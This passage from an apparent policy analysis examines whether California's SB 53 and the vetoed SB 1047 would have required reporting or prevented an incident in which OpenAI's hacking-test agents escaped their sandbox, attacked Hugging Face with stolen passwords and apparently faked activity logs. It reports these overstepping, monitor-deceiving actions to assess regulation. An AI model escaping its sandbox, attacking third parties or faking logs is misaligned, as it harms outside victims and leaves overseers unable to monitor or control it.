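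The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Faking activity logs looks very much like such deception. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception. KQED reported that the exclusion covers the sort of test OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to measure hacking.

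The office may have thought that the attack did not demonstrate a large enough increase in catastrophic risk. It also answered before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. Given what is now known, OpenAI arguably did have to report, and the state's August answer is worth reexamining.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It covered any loss of control that damaged property rights, and any deception of a developer outside a test designed to provoke it, with no need to show an increased risk of catastrophe. The September amendments removed that wording. Yet a press release from Senator Scott Wiener described the reporting rule as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", which makes it sound much wider than the signed text.

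### Would SB 1047 have worked better?

When KQED asked Wiener about the attack in July, he said he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was more critical of the compromise and told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

He is probably right about reporting. According to Inside Global Tech's summary, SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm in any of four ways, and two of them fit here. A covered model had autonomously done something no user had asked for, since OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to attack another company. The sandbox, a technical control, had also failed badly. OpenAI has not published what these models cost to train, but they were very likely above the bill's thresholds.

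The difficult part of the definition is "demonstrably increases the risk", but a court would probably have accepted that the risk had risen. Hundreds of hacking agents with stolen passwords can do more damage on the open internet than in a sandbox, and the bill counted crimes by poorly supervised models as a route to critical harm, wherever the crimes happened. OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed abilities the models already had, and that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. No court ever considered the definition.

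A report on the break-in alone might not have achieved much, because OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it after learning of the incident, and it went public within days of linking the attack to its test. The earlier warnings matter more. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity also met the definition, the Attorney General could have known about the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

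It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill banned releasing risky models or using them for anything other than training and testing, and this was a test. The shutdown rule would have helped only once somebody noticed that the agents were loose. OpenAI would have needed a plan for taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm, but lawyers could have argued for years about what reasonable care means when a company deliberately tests a model's ability to hack.

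Calvin put more weight on audits. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. They looked at 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to check whether the company had met its safety duties, and OpenAI could not have excluded that question. But the first yearly audits were not due until 2026, so the auditor might not have finished by July.

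A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. That is plausible for audits and reporting, though the industry might have delayed the law in court. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets. Khanna still preferred federal regulation and wanted a national institute to oversee reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that legislators could update it as threats changed.

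### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. A month after disclosing the attack, it asked California to make the law stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet higher security standards throughout development.

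These rules would have addressed what went wrong. They would also have cost OpenAI's smaller rivals more, relative to their size, since OpenAI was already paying for such safeguards. OpenAI said the safeguards had required a lot of engineering and computing power and had delayed its research. It could have been motivated by both safety and competitive advantage.

In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the existing law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group said the company had promised to publish risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models. If that is true, it is the kind of broken promise that SB 53 lets the state punish without waiting for harm. Bauer-Kahan had told the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company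 was complying.

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2 October) reported that his office then served OpenAI with a subpoena. Bonta sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes a case built on older legal ideas, with the claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a "public nuisance", a wrong that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

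So California could act against a developer without SB 1047, but it had trouble finding out what had happened. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the right to see the company's full safety plan and audit report, and required OpenAI to keep detailed records of its tests before releasing a model. Those provisions might have helped Bonta more than the bill's fines.

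Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen other contributors, treats SB 53 as a first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. It concludes that California must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. (Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, was one of its advisers and has since joined OpenAI.)

### Wiener goes to Congress

In November 2026 San Francisco elected Wiener to the US House of Representatives seat held by Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. Public First Action, a campaign group that Anthropic helps fund, spent more than $3 million supporting him. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also backed him with hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Mission Local.

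The spending is open to criticism because Anthropic obtained many of the amendments to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, and then helped fund a group that spent heavily to elect the author of both bills to Congress, where he may help write federal rules for the company. Supporters of SB 1047 had raised similar suspicions about Newsom and his donors, though less money was involved.

But the spending came after both bills, and Wiener had been working on AI safety since early 2023, before Anthropic had taken a position on either bill. On 3 September, two months before the election, he also joined Bores and other legislators in calling for the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow down, so he was not simply saying what those companies wanted to hear.
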